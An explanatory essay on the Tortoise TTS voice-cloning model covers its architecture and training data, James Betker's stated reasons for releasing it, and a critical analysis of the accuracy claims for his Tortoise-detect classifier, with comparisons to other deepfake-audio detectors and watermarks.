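# The Tortoise TTS README: James Betker's Ethical Considerations and Detection Classifier

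## The model before its release: how Tortoise worked and what it was trained on

Tortoise TTS is an open-source text-to-speech program that can imitate a person's voice from a few short recordings. James Betker built it alone, on his own computers, and released the second version in late April 2022. People know that version's README (the introductory document on a software project's front page) mainly for its ethics section. In that section of *TorToiSe* (2022), Betker explained why he published a voice-cloning system that others could misuse and listed what he was withholding. He also introduced a classifier that estimates whether a clip came from Tortoise.

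Betker was a hobbyist at the time. In the README he called himself a tinkerer with a bachelor's degree in computer science. On his blog he traced the hobby to the start of 2020, when he tried on a whim to make some old analogue-TV-quality videos look modern. He worked at Google until sometime in 2022, then joined OpenAI as a research engineer. In *I've Joined OpenAI*, Betker (2022) described the move as finally stepping into the machine-learning industry. The README ends with a notice that his employer had no part in Tortoise.

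Voice cloning means generating new speech that imitates a particular person. By Betker's account, little published work in 2022 attempted it the way he did. His later paper on Tortoise, *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (Betker, 2023), described a field that had largely kept to efficient models and small datasets, with many of the best systems closed to outsiders. His samples page, *tortoise v2 examples*, compared Tortoise with the popular Tacotron 2 and with NaturalVoice, a Microsoft system from May 2022. Each of those spoke in a single voice learned from 24 hours of recordings. Tortoise imitated the voice in whatever clips the user supplied, so a new voice required no new training. Betker was judging competitors to his own system, and he had only five NaturalVoice samples to go by.

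### How a sentence becomes speech

Tortoise's design follows that of DALL-E, OpenAI's 2021 image generator, but it produces speech instead of pictures. To have Tortoise read a sentence from a novel in a friend's voice, a user types the sentence and supplies reference clips, which are short recordings of the friend talking. Betker recommended at least three clips of about ten seconds each.

A small neural network, the conditioning encoder, converts each clip into a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. The program then averages the vectors. If the clips are x₁ to xₙ and the encoder is E, the voice vector is

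c = (E(x₁) + E(x₂) + … + E(xₙ)) / n

This vector encodes the voice's pitch, tone and speed, and even a lisp, along with background noise and the reverberation of the room. Because the program simply averages the clips' vectors, a user can mix clips of two people to get a voice somewhere between them, which the *TorToiSe* README recommends trying.

The next stage is a model built on GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. It predicts the next token in a sequence, where a token is one item from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary includes 8,192 speech tokens, each standing for a brief stretch of sound. According to Betker's *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc* (2022), one token represents 1,024 audio samples, at about 22,000 samples a second, so each token covers about 46 milliseconds and a three-second sentence takes about 65 tokens.

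The GPT-style model receives the voice vector, then the text, and continues the sequence with speech tokens. Each token depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole utterance s₁ … s_T is a product:

p(s₁ … s_T | c, text) = ∏ p(s_t | c, text, s₁ … s_{t−1})

Tortoise draws each token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.8, a method called nucleus sampling. It repeats this for the whole sentence many times to collect a large number of candidates. Betker found that always taking the most probable token usually gives a drawn-out "uhhh" or silence.

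Many of the candidates Tortoise generates are bad. Betker's first announcement of the model, *DALL E for TTS* (2022), gives the example of a sentence about three pigs that ended in one endlessly dragged syllable. His remedy was a scoring model, CLVP (contrastive language-voice pretraining), which he trained on pairs of text and speech tokens to score matching pairs high and mismatched pairs low. The program scores every candidate against the user's sentence and keeps the best. Because CLVP works on the tokens, the program doesn't have to turn the rejected candidates into sound, which would take far longer. Version 2 also had a minor companion model, CVVP, that compared the candidates with the reference clips. Betker could hear a difference with CVVP but had no measurement of it, and he thought Tortoise would do very well without the model.

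Decoding the winning candidate's tokens directly produces nearly unintelligible speech, because the 1,024-fold compression removes so much detail. A diffusion model restores the detail. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, over 64 steps, until a mel spectrogram remains, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band from moment to moment. The diffusion model has its own voice vector, computed from the same clips, which specifies the kind of voice to restore. At every step, the program also exaggerates the difference between a prediction that uses the voice and the speech content and one that ignores both. Betker considered this exaggeration extremely important for quality.

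Last, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into an audible waveform. Betker used UnivNet, a free vocoder built by others, which worked well even on voices outside its training data.

### The speech-token encoder

Tortoise also has a speech-token encoder, a type of network known as a VQVAE, which version 2 does not use when generating speech. The GPT-style model could learn to produce speech tokens only from examples, so the encoder converted recorded speech into tokens for training. It takes a spectrogram, shrinks it by a further factor of four, and replaces each piece of the result with an entry from a codebook of 8,192. The GPT-style model learned to predict these tokens from the transcripts of the recordings. CLVP also learned from such tokens, as did the diffusion model for most of its training.

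When a user generates speech, the GPT-style model produces the tokens, since there is no recording to translate into them. The reference clips go through the conditioning encoder, which takes spectrograms directly as input.

A VQVAE also has a decoder, which turns tokens back into a spectrogram, and version 1 of Tortoise relied on it. Betker's README of March 2022, *Tortoise-TTS*, describes a pipeline in which the VQVAE first produced a low-quality spectrogram and a diffusion model then turned it into raw audio. In version 2, the diffusion model works from the GPT-style model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it chooses a token, which hold more information than the tokens do. After this change, the VQVAE was needed only for training. Betker wrote that the change improved quality more than any other decision he made about the diffusion model.

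A person with the version 2 weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) can clone a voice without the speech-token encoder. But to fine-tune the GPT-style model, or train it further, on many hours of one speaker, for example, they would need the encoder, which Betker held back, to convert the recordings into the same 8,192 tokens.

### The training data

Betker described his speech data several times, and the descriptions do not match. In the February 2022 post he reported about 18 million clips of 2 to 12 seconds, with a mean of about 4 seconds, which comes to about 20,000 hours. He had collected the audio mainly from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube and cut it at silences. He then used classifiers he had trained himself to remove clips with background music, echo, noise, poor sound quality or several people talking at once. He transcribed the clips with ocotillo, another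 of his programs. He declined to release the collection because, he said, the recordings did not always have permissive licences.

By late April the README put the training data at about 50,000 hours, mostly audiobooks. According to the 2023 paper, 896 of those hours came from two public datasets of transcribed speech, LibriTTS and HiFiTTS. The other 49,000 hours were audiobooks and podcasts that Betker had scraped from the internet, and he would have scraped more if he had had the disk space. The scraped clips run from 5 to 20 seconds.

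The 20,000 hours may be an early stage of the 49,000, but nothing Betker wrote establishes this. The paper does not mention YouTube. The February clips averaged 4 seconds, so a 5-second minimum would have excluded a large share of them, and Betker must at least have cut the audio again if he used the same recordings. A description of the February data is therefore weak evidence about what version 2 was trained on. The samples page also refers to "millions of hours of speech", which is at least forty times the figure in the README and is probably a mistake.

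### Hardware and speed

Betker trained version 2 on a home-built server with eight Nvidia RTX 3090s, graphics cards made for gaming. He put the server's price at about $15,000. *My deep learning rig* (Betker, 2022) describes two servers in his basement utility room, inside an enclosure of cinderblocks and sheet metal with fans to draw off the heat. He rented out the second server, which had seven cards, to strangers over the internet, and the income covered the electricity and spare parts.

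Betker gave different accounts of how long the training took. In March 2022 he wrote that he had used six cards for most of six months, in April that he had used eight cards for several months, and in the paper that he had used eight cards for a year. The March figure can only refer to version 1. The year in the paper may cover the whole effort.

The models were small for their kind. The GPT-style model has 420 million parameters (weights) and the diffusion model has 292 million, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 12 billion for DALL-E. Betker thought the design would improve considerably with size, but he could not afford the hardware for larger models, which need much faster connections between GPUs.

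Tortoise was also slow, hence the name. On a K80, an old Nvidia data-centre card, a medium-sized sentence took about two minutes. For version 1, Betker had estimated that 5 seconds of speech would take 30 seconds to generate on the latest hardware. Most of the delay came from the method, which generates many candidates token by token and then runs a diffusion model over the best. In ecosyste.ms' *tortoise-tts*, a later copy of the project's front page, contributors report much faster generation, at about a quarter to a third of a second per second of speech on a card with 4 gigabytes of memory.

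### From the first models to version 2

The project had a name by 3 November 2021, when Betker (2021), in *Triforce*, outlined a method for generating any medium with three networks and announced that he was using it to build a speech model. He hoped people might use the model to record audiobooks or as a stand-in for voice actors. He had already spent several months gathering speech data.

Betker made the first commit to the code repository on 27 January 2022. In the post of 3 February, he announced that he had finished training a first set of models, linked to the code and promised to release the weights within weeks. On 10 March, Betker (2022) released them in *Tortoise TTS Update*, with a script that downloads them automatically and a notebook for running the model on Google's computers, so anyone could now use Tortoise. He was pleased with the rhythm and intonation but called the audio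 quality "subpar", which he blamed on the diffusion model.

Betker spent much of the spring replacing his earlier diffusion model, which had trained on short pieces of 11 kHz audio that gave it little context. In *Improving Diffusion Models for TTS* (2022), posted on 22 March, he described a change that he called a breakthrough and obvious in hindsight. The diffusion model would produce spectrograms, and an existing vocoder would turn them into waveforms. He published his design document for the finished system on 25 April. The citation file in the repository, *TorToiSe text-to-speech* (Betker, 2022), dates version 2.0 to 28 April. Betker added that file and the README's section on the classifier in the same update.

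The README that accompanied the March weights has no ethics section and doesn't mention misuse. Betker wrote it on 10 March, and it was unchanged on 18 April. Its answer to how to train such a model begins "Frankly - you don't." But the obstacles he named were the months of computing and the copyright in the recordings, and he offered to help anyone who really wanted to try. Within a few weeks he was deliberately withholding the training details because of what a larger model might do. The ethics section must have been added after 18 April, and it appears in the README for version 2.1, dated 2 May. By then a weaker Tortoise had been publicly available for about seven weeks.

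## Spring 2022: the reasons Betker gave for releasing the model

Betker opened the "Ethical Considerations" section of *TorToiSe* by admitting that version 2 worked considerably better than he had planned. As he listened to the output of his last few versions, he began to wonder whether he had "an ethically unsound project" on his hands. People could misuse a voice-cloning program in many ways, he wrote, and it took little creativity to think of them. He did not name any. After some thought he decided to release the model, for five reasons:

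1. Tortoise is mainly good at reading books and speaking poetry. It handles other forms of speech badly.
2. The training data does not have the voices of public figures. Tortoise will attempt such a voice if a user supplies recordings, but the result would not fool most people.
3. A larger model and dataset could probably overcome both of these limits. For that reason Betker is withholding the details of how he trained the model, "pending community feedback".
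4. He is releasing a classifier that tells people whether a clip came from Tortoise.
5. If a tinkerer with a bachelor's degree and a $15,000 computer can build this, any motivated corporation or state can too. Betker would prefer to have it in the open, so that everyone knows what machine learning can do.

Betker noticed the narrow range and the unconvincing celebrity voices in the finished model. He did not claim to have designed these limits or to have chosen the data to keep public figures out. He did decide to withhold the training details and publish a classifier. His remark about corporations and states is an argument for openness in general. If it is sound, it would also justify releasing a much better voice cloner without Tortoise's weaknesses.

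### Books, poetry and other speech

The claim about range is plausible, since most of the training data was audiobooks, but Betker reported no test of it, and his own demonstrations went well beyond literature. The samples page, which he published under his account name, jbetker, has 20 texts, each in 18 voices. They include Dickinson, Frost and *The Great Gatsby*, but also texts labelled as ESPN basketball coverage, a New York Times piece on Covid, a Rolling Stone review and an interview about spacecraft. He did not grade the samples, and some may well be poor, since he presented them as the full set from which he had picked his favourites.

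Users also had some control over delivery. Betker advised them to choose reference clips spoken the way they wanted the output to sound. They could also put an emotional phrase in square brackets before the text. Given "[I am really sad,] Please feed me", Tortoise speaks only the last three words, in a sad tone. On the samples page, Betker called this effect subtle and noted that it is weaker with many voices.

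Even if the claim is right, it rules out less misuse than it seems to. A fake voicemail or a fabricated statement can be two sentences in an even tone, which is close to audiobook narration. A fake telephone conversation is harder because the caller has to answer quickly, and Tortoise was too slow for that. Its slowness was probably a better protection against that kind of fraud than its bias toward audiobook-style speech, but Betker did not list it among his reasons.

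### The voices of public figures

It is not clear how Betker knew that the data contained no public figures. Listening to the 49,000 hours of audiobooks and podcasts he had scraped would take one person more than five years without a break. Well-known people often appear on podcasts, and actors narrate many audiobooks. None of the filters he described in *DALL E for TTS* identified the speaker. He may have added such a filter later, but he does not mention one in the README. One of the voices he labelled as coming from the training set is "train_dotrice", presumably Roy Dotrice, the British actor who narrated the *Game of Thrones* audiobooks. Betker most likely had politicians and film stars in mind, and the claim may be roughly true of them.

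Even if that claim is entirely true, it gives a public figure little protection, because Tortoise can imitate voices that were not in its training data. The GPT-style model gets its information about the speaker only from the voice vector. During training, it had to predict the speech of a great many people, guided each time by a voice vector, so memorising any one of them would have helped little. It had to learn a general relation between the vector and the pitch, tone and pace of the speech that follows. When a user supplies clips of a new speaker, the encoder produces a new vector and the model applies the same relation. Researchers call this zero-shot imitation, meaning imitation without any training on that voice.

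In version 2.1, for example, Betker added a "random" voice option. When the user chooses it, the program projects a random vector onto the space of voice vectors and speaks in the voice of a person who does not exist and so could not be in any dataset.

Tortoise does imitate voices less well when they are absent from its training data, and here the evidence supports Betker. In the README for version 2.1, he wrote that voices from the training set seemed to produce more realistic output than others. He used stronger wording by version 2.3, dated 12 May, writing in the copy that AlphaNeural hosts that the training-set voices "perform far better than the others". An imitation of a film star would therefore normally be worse than an imitation of one of the audiobook narrators. Betker reported no listening test to show how much worse it would be or whether it would fool people.

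Betker appears to have supplied film stars' voices with *TorToiSe*. The program's file list has 23 included voices, five of them labelled as training voices. The other 18 include "deniro", "freeman", "jlaw", "halle" and "weaver", which seem to refer to Robert De Niro, Morgan Freeman, Jennifer Lawrence, Halle Berry and Sigourney Weaver. The folder names do not prove whose voices are inside, but Betker told users "You will be familiar with many of them", with a smiley. Each folder held recordings of the speaker for use as reference clips. He did not mention whether any of the speakers had agreed. In the May rewording, he recommended these voices to anyone who wanted to see how well Tortoise could do zero-shot mimicry.

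Betker also gave instructions for adding voices that were not on the list. He wrote that YouTube interviews, audiobooks and podcasts were good sources of clips, and he named a program for downloading audio from YouTube. Version 2.1 also let users save a voice vector as a small file and generate speech from that file alone, so one person could prepare a voice and share it with others who had no recordings of the speaker. The same document contains the reassurance about public figures, who are the people with the most interviews on YouTube.

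As one would expect, some users imitated celebrities. Staff at Paperspace, a company that rents out computing power, wrote a tutorial called *How to quickly clone your voice with TorToiSe Text-To-Speech*, with working examples that included celebrities they had "sourced for our own amusement". They advised against cloning anyone without express permission, except for parody and experimentation. The tutorial does not measure how convincing the results were, but it does show that imitating celebrities was an ordinary thing to try.

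Betker's reason also doesn't address people who aren't famous. Their voices are equally absent from the training data, and three ten-second recordings of a colleague or a former partner are easy to get. Celebrities may be harder to impersonate because so many listeners know exactly how they sound, so an imitation too rough to pass for Morgan Freeman might still pass for someone whose voice the listener doesn't know well.

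Under the heading "Diversity", Betker wrote that he had made no effort to balance the dataset, and that Tortoise would therefore be "particularly poor" at the voices of minorities and of people with strong accents. He gave no figures. Tortoise imitates a voice less reliably the further it is from the training data, which is also why it reproduces film stars worse than audiobook narrators. The Paperspace staff may have seen a related problem when some of their slowly spoken recordings came back with an English accent that the speaker did not have. People whose voices Tortoise reproduces badly are harder to impersonate with it, but they also cannot use it to narrate a book in their own voice. Betker treated this poor performance as a defect and did not count it among his reasons for release.

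### Whether others would have built it anyway

Betker's last reason takes up two sentences in the README. Written out with its unstated steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One hobbyist with a $15,000 computer built Tortoise.
2. Corporations and states have far more money and skill than that.
3. So any corporation or state that wants such a system can have one, whatever Betker does.
4. So withholding Tortoise would prevent little harm.
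5. The public is better off knowing what machine learning can do, and an open release helps people to know it.
6. So it is better to release Tortoise than to withhold it.

The first three steps are strong. Betker had shown that the cost was low by building the model himself, although the sum leaves out his skill and months of training. The fourth step does not follow from the third. A state could build its own voice cloner, but giving one to everybody could still add harm, because most of those who might misuse it are not states.

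A little notation makes this clearer. Suppose that misusing a cloned voice is worth g to somebody, that building a system would cost them b, and that downloading and running one would cost them d, counting money, time and effort together. Without a release, they go ahead only if g is greater than b. With a release, they go ahead if g is greater than d. The release therefore changes what people do when

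d < g < b

Betker's premise concerns actors like an intelligence agency that badly wants a voice cloner. The agency's g is above b, so the release makes no difference to it. The objection concerns harassers and small-time swindlers, for whom b means a home-built server, months of training and considerable knowledge of machine learning, while d means an Nvidia card or Google's hardware, plus an afternoon with the instructions.

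Developers of other synthetic media have reasoned as Betker did. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, June 2022) reports interviews with eleven members of a project that makes free software for deepfakes, which are videos that put one person's face on another's body. Many believed that the technology would advance with or without them. "This genie's out of the bottle", one said. A project leader, discussing the likelihood that somebody had used the software to try to influence an election, said that the culprits would otherwise have found another app.

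Widder and colleagues answered that open release lets unscrupulous users reach their goals "without the 'friction' of rebuilding code from scratch". This is the gap between b and d. They agreed with the developers that no single project can stop the technology altogether, because that would take agreement among many companies, states and volunteers who do not coordinate with each other. The software developer and open-source activist Coraline Ada Ehmke was more critical in a talk on the study, listing inevitability among four arguments developers use to deny responsibility for their work and asking whether these were "comforting fictions".

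The argument suited the deepfake project better than Tortoise, because a release adds less when there are more substitutes. The original face-swapping code had already circulated widely, and the members could name several rival programs, so d was low whether or not their own project existed. If Betker was right that little comparable work existed, a person who wanted to clone voices from a few clips in April 2022 had few free alternatives to Tortoise apart from the weaker version 1.

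The remaining claim is that the public should know. Several of the deepfake developers held a version of it, which they called "inoculation". They argued that people who see plenty of fakes stop believing everything they are shown, as people learned to doubt photographs once Photoshop became common. Releasing the model also helps defenders, though Betker did not make this point. A researcher who has the weights can generate thousands of fake clips, look for telltale traces and train a detector on the clips. Outside researchers can't do this with a system that a company keeps private.

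I would not call the two considerations equally relevant to the weights, and they support different acts.

Samples are enough to inform the public. When Betker (2022) updated the code in late April, he titled the samples page "These words were never spoken." Anyone who played the clips beside the real recordings could learn what machine learning could do without downloading anything. The needs of defenders are a better argument for releasing the weights, though giving the weights to researchers who asked would also meet those needs. Inoculating the public could also do harm, since people who learn to distrust fakes may distrust genuine recordings as well. One of the deepfake developers found it scary to think that nobody might trust video evidence any more.

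### What Betker held back

Betker had good grounds for expecting a larger model to overcome Tortoise's limits. In the *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc*, he reported that his smaller trial models worked but were poor at handling many voices. The full-size model still underfitted its data, meaning that it was too small to learn all the patterns in the recordings. Increasing the model's size had already improved imitation once, and he saw no reason why a further increase would not do the same.

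This was why he withheld the training details. The phrase "pending community feedback" suggests the question was still open, but he did not say whose feedback he wanted or what would change his mind. Elsewhere in the README, he wrote that he had no plans to release the training configurations or methodology. Under the heading "Send me feedback!" he asked people to tell him about neat things they had found they could do with Tortoise.

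Betker withheld less than his wording might suggest. Anyone could download the code and the weights needed to generate speech. The README gave the amount of data, the hardware and the name of his training program, and the design document gave the number of layers in each main network and their widths. Outsiders lacked the exact settings and procedure, as well as the speech-token encoder, which Betker did not mention in the ethics section. In the abstract of his later paper, he wrote that he had open-sourced all the trained weights, which overlooks the encoder.

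Betker explained that he was keeping quiet because of what larger models might do, but a few paragraphs later he encouraged readers to think about building one. He wrote that the main parts of Tortoise were standard transformers, which had improved steadily with size in language models, and asked readers to imagine a speech model as large as GPT-3, more than 400 times the size of his largest network. He then invited any "ethical organization" with computing power to spare to get in touch, but did not explain how he would judge whether an organization was ethical. His caution and his invitation are compatible if he wanted the larger model to exist but wanted a say in who built it.

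His silence about training fits less easily with his remark about corporations and states. If any motivated corporation can build a voice cloner from scratch, it can certainly work out how to enlarge one whose design is public. Withholding the training details could hinder only people with fewer resources, such as hobbyists and small firms, whom the remark leaves out. The order in which he released things still has some merit, because he could publish the training details later but could never recall the weights once people had copied them.

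Betker also placed no conditions on use. Open-source licences do not allow a developer to forbid particular purposes. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of such licences, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too", as Widder explained in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). The deepfake developers instead published a statement of acceptable uses and refused technical help to anyone who wanted to make pornography. Betker could have asked users to get a speaker's consent, but did not. Hugging Face, which hosts Tortoise's weights, later proposed a stricter option in *Voice Cloning with Consent*, in which the program clones a voice only after the speaker has agreed aloud. However, a user with some skill could delete this check from a program running on their own computer. Several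 of the deepfake developers gave the same reason for not building filters or watermarks into their software.

The classifier is a separate program that examines a finished clip, so a person who makes a fake with Tortoise cannot switch it off. It can help only if someone who hears the clip thinks to run it and the result is correct.

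## The classifier: how it works and what its accuracy claim shows

Betker calls the classifier Tortoise-detect in the README. To check a suspicious recording, a user runs a one-line command that names the audio file, and a short script, is_this_from_tortoise.py, estimates the probability that Tortoise produced the clip. Betker told users in *TorToiSe* that they needed an Nvidia graphics card to generate speech, but the classifier runs on any computer. Its weights are in a separate file, so users can check a clip without downloading the speech models.

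The instructions for using the classifier seem to have been added to the README slightly later than the ethics section. In the Hugging Face copy of the project, *tortoise-tts-v2* (jbetker, 2022), an update added them on 2 May 2022, four days after the release date in the citation file. The GitHub copy may have had them sooner. The update did not change the ethics section, so for a short time the README probably referred readers to a "tortoise-detect" section that did not exist yet.

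In the same update, Betker fixed a mistake in the download step. His code had used the name "classifier" for a file named "classifier.pth", so the program would have skipped it. Until then, the classifier could work only for people who already had the file, such as those who had generated speech with Tortoise, which downloads all the models at once.

### From a recording to a probability

The classifier takes in the raw waveform, a list of numbers that trace the sound's vibration. Tortoise's output has 24,000 of these numbers per second of speech. The network first applies a convolution, which slides small filters along the recording to pick up short patterns. This turns the single list into 32 parallel lists, each tracking a different pattern.

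Each of the next five stages applies two blocks of convolutions, whose filters span five positions, then cuts the lists to a quarter of their length and doubles their number. After the fifth stage there are 32 × 2⁵ = 1,024 lists, each 4⁵ = 1,024 times shorter than the recording, so one position corresponds to about 43 milliseconds of Tortoise's output.

The network then reduces the 1,024 lists to 512 and passes them through four attention blocks, in which each position can draw on information from all the others. After that it keeps only the first position, a set of 512 numbers, and a final layer converts these into two scores, z₀ for Tortoise and z₁ for real speech. The program turns the scores into a probability:

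p(Tortoise) = e^z₀ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

The attention blocks let the first position reflect sound from anywhere in the audio the network receives. The classifying function does not limit the length of that audio. The script that loads the file determines how much of it the network receives.

The function returns one score for the whole clip, whatever its length, and does not show which seconds look suspicious. Nothing Betker published indicates how it would score a genuine interview with a generated sentence inserted.

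A comment in the code describes the result as true or false, but the function returns a probability. Betker did not recommend a threshold, so users have to decide whether 60% is enough to accuse somebody of faking a recording. Networks of this kind are often overconfident, and Betker did not publish a comparison of the scores with actual results. A score of 99% therefore does not mean that Tortoise made 99 out of every 100 clips with that score.

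According to the same comment, the classifier's two possible outputs are "coming from Tortoise" and "real". Speech from another generator fits neither description, but if the classifier works as intended, it will put that speech in the same class as a genuine recording.

Betker did not explain which features of the audio the classifier uses. Since it works on the waveform, it could use fine detail, including faint traces left by Tortoise's vocoder, UnivNet. If it relies on those traces, it might also flag speech from unrelated programs that use UnivNet.

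### A perfect score on two folders

Betker reported the classifier's accuracy in a single sentence of the README, which says it has "100% accuracy on the contents of the results/ and voices/ folders". The results folder held the clips for his samples page, so nearly everything in it came from Tortoise. The voices folder held the reference clips, which are recordings of real people.

Anyone could check the claim, since both the clips and the classifier were public. Betker soon moved the sample clips to a folder called "examples", according to jbetker's file list, but the README for version 2.1 still pointed to "results". A reader who wanted to repeat the test would have had to find the new folder.

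It is a weak test, though, mainly because Betker did not say whether the classifier was trained on these clips. Developers normally test a classifier on examples held out of training, because a network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. The README does not describe the classifier's training data, and the code gives only the network's structure. The *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc* covers the five networks that generate speech, not the classifier. Betker may well have kept the two folders out of training, but he didn't document it.

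Even if he did, the two folders differ in ways unrelated to whether a person or a program is speaking. Betker's script for building the samples page links to the generated clips as MP3 files and to the reference clips as WAV files. MP3 compression discards part of the sound and leaves its own traces. A classifier that had learned only to recognise those traces would have sorted almost all of these clips correctly.

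The exceptions are a few clips from Tacotron 2, the older system Betker used for comparison. They were stored in the results folder as MP3s, and the samples page links to three of them. If the classifier labelled those three as not Tortoise, it was doing more than recognising the file format. Betker did not say whether he counted them, and three clips would be weak evidence. I doubt the classifier relies only on file format, but a perfect score on these folders can't rule that out.

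The number of test clips also limits what a perfect score shows. If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after a perfect score on n clips, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

For an illustration with numbers close to Betker's, the samples page has 360 generated clips in 18 voices. If the classifier caught all 360 and the clips were independent, it could still miss up to 0.8% of Tortoise's output. There were far fewer real recordings, between 54 and 90 if each voice had three to five reference clips, the range Betker worked in. If the classifier flagged none of about 60 real clips, it could still wrongly flag up to 5% of real speech.

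However, the clips were not independent. Recordings of one actor are likely to share a microphone and a room, so a classifier that gets one right will probably get the others right. In the worst case, each voice counts as a single test, and the exact formula with n = 18 gives an upper limit of about 15%. These figures are error rates that a perfect score on so few voices can't rule out, not estimates of the classifier's real error rate, which may be much lower.

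The real recordings were also probably cleaner than most. Betker told users to avoid reference clips with background noise, music or echo, and clips from phone calls or speeches given through loudspeakers. If he followed this advice, the voices folder contains hardly any of the kind of speech people usually want to check. He gave no false-positive rate for ordinary recordings, such as a voicemail or a phone video filmed in the street.

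Betker also did not report how well the classifier recognises Tortoise's speech after the audio has been altered. Messaging apps compress audio heavily, phone lines remove the high frequencies, and a clip that has passed through several people's phones may have picked up noise. These changes can hide the traces that a detector relies on or add new ones. The MP3 samples are some evidence that the classifier tolerates compression, but only of one mild and common kind. This is perhaps the most serious gap, because a fraudulent voice message would normally reach its victim through a phone.

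The README also reports no test on fine-tuned versions, and Tortoise itself changed after Betker made the 100% claim. He introduced a larger CLVP on 12 May and removed CVVP on 17 May, according to the version history in a later copy of *TorToiSe*. Those two models only choose among candidates, so these changes should not affect the sound very much.

Coqui, which published a free text-to-speech toolkit, also changed the later stages in its own version of Tortoise. Coqui's *Source code for TTS.tts.models.tortoise* has the same classifier settings as Betker's program, but it offers different ways to remove noise in the diffusion model, with as few as 10 steps. Coqui's documentation does not report whether the classifier still recognises the resulting audio.

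No independent test of Tortoise-detect is known, either of Betker's version or of a later one. His sentence about the two folders gives the only accuracy figure for it.

### What a positive result means

Right after the accuracy claim, Betker told readers to treat the classifier's output only as a "strong signal", because classifiers can be fooled and false positives were "not impossible". This is good advice, but "not impossible" is too mild. Anyone who checks enough real recordings should expect false positives, and they matter more when fakes are rare.

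In a hypothetical example, a very good classifier detects 99% of Tortoise clips and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. A website runs it on 100,000 uploads, 100 of which came from Tortoise.

- Of the 100 Tortoise clips, the classifier flags 99.
- Of the 99,900 real clips, it flags 999.

The website now has 1,098 flagged clips, and only 99 of them, about 9%, came from Tortoise. The other 91% are recordings of real people. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and π the share of Tortoise clips among everything checked, then the share of flagged clips that are really from Tortoise is

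dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The same classifier is far more useful to someone who already has reasons for suspicion. If a journalist receives a damaging recording from an anonymous source and thinks there is an even chance that it is a Tortoise fake (π = 0.5), a flag raises the probability to 99%. The flag is a strong signal in both cases, since it multiplies the odds by 99, but the website's clips start from odds of 1 to 999.

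To use the classifier for screening, the website would need a much lower false-positive rate. At one in 10,000, about 91% of the flagged clips would be from Tortoise. But to demonstrate a rate that low, somebody would have to run the classifier on about 30,000 independent real recordings without a single false positive (by the rule of three), and Betker's voices folder is several hundred times too small for that.

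A negative result is just as easy to misread. A low score from the classifier is some evidence that Tortoise didn't make the clip, but a different program may have faked it. This limitation mattered less in spring 2022, when there were few free alternatives. If Tortoise now accounted for one in a hundred fake voice clips, a classifier that detected every Tortoise clip and nothing else would miss 99% of the fakes.

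Some people have presented the classifier as a detector of all AI-generated voices. *Deepfake Audio Detection* (AIAnytime, 2023), published in May 2023, contains the code for a small web app titled "AI-Generated Voice Detection". The app uses Betker's network with the same settings and loads a weights file of the same name. But AIAnytime changed a comment in Betker's code about a clip "coming from Tortoise" to refer to AI generation in general, and the app shows users how likely it is that their audio is "AI Generated". It includes a warning that detectors make mistakes but doesn't mention that this one looks only for Tortoise's output. A person who uploads a fake from another service could get a low percentage and reasonably conclude that the voice is real.

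Another possible problem is that the app converts every recording to 22,000 samples a second, whereas Tortoise produces 24,000. The network receives the samples without their rate, so at the wrong rate every sound would reach it at a slightly different pitch and speed. AIAnytime published no test of whether this affects the results.

### Detectors for one model, general detectors and watermarks

A detector for a single model, such as Tortoise-detect, doesn't need any cooperation from the person who makes the fake. Its developer needs comparable supplies of real speech and of the model's output, and the output is easy to get if the model is open.

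An example is the *StyleTTS 2 Detector*, which recognises speech from StyleTTS 2, another open text-to-speech model. Its developer, mrfakename, has no connection with the makers of StyleTTS 2 and adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, using almost 10,000 real and fake clips. The real clips came from LibriTTS-R, a public collection of people reading aloud, and mrfakename made the fake ones by having StyleTTS 2 speak texts from the same collection.

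This pairing removes some of the irrelevant differences that weaken Betker's test. Both classes contain the same sort of text, so the detector gains little by learning what the speakers talk about. The description also reveals a likely weakness, since LibriTTS-R contains careful reading but no phone calls or arguments. The page gives no accuracy figure, which Betker did provide, but it does describe the training data, whereas readers can only guess what Tortoise-detect was trained on.

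The developer is also more specific about where the detector may fail. It was trained only on the original StyleTTS 2, and mrfakename warns that it may not identify fine-tuned versions properly. Tortoise-detect probably has the same limitation, because fine-tuning changes the model's output and Betker's README does not mention any fine-tuned clips. This would be a considerable weakness, since anyone who wants a very convincing copy of one voice has good reason to fine-tune.

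Detectors sometimes work on audio from models they were not trained on. The demonstration page, *Did StyleTTS 2 Generate It?*, says that the detector also works on Kokoro, a newer model based on StyleTTS 2's design. Related models may leave similar traces. But the page gives no figures for this, and the original description warns that the detector does not work on other text-to-speech models.

ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning as an online service, also has a classifier for its own audio. Customers generate speech on the company's computers, so the company knows which versions of its model are in use and can retrain the classifier whenever it changes one. Betker lacked this advantage because he couldn't know what people did with Tortoise after they downloaded it.

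A general detector tries to recognise generated speech from any source. It also needs no help from the faker, but its developer has to collect examples from many generators and keep adding new ones. Otherwise it may miss a new system that leaves different traces from the older ones it was trained on. *AI Voice Deepfake Detector*, a page run by a text-to-speech vendor, offers a detector of this kind built on HuBERT, a speech model from Meta. It analyses up to 60 seconds of audio and reports the probability that the clip is AI-generated, along with a confidence rating. A general detector usually fits the question of someone with a suspicious voicemail better, since they want to know whether their relative really said those words and hardly care which program produced them.

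A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden signal that the generating program adds to the audio and a matching program looks for later. Because the developer chooses the signal, false positives can be extremely rare. For example, if the watermark is a sequence of 32 ones and zeros, and reading an unmarked recording gives random digits, a real recording would match the whole sequence about once in four billion attempts. A detector that looks for accidental traces would need an enormous test to show a rate that low.

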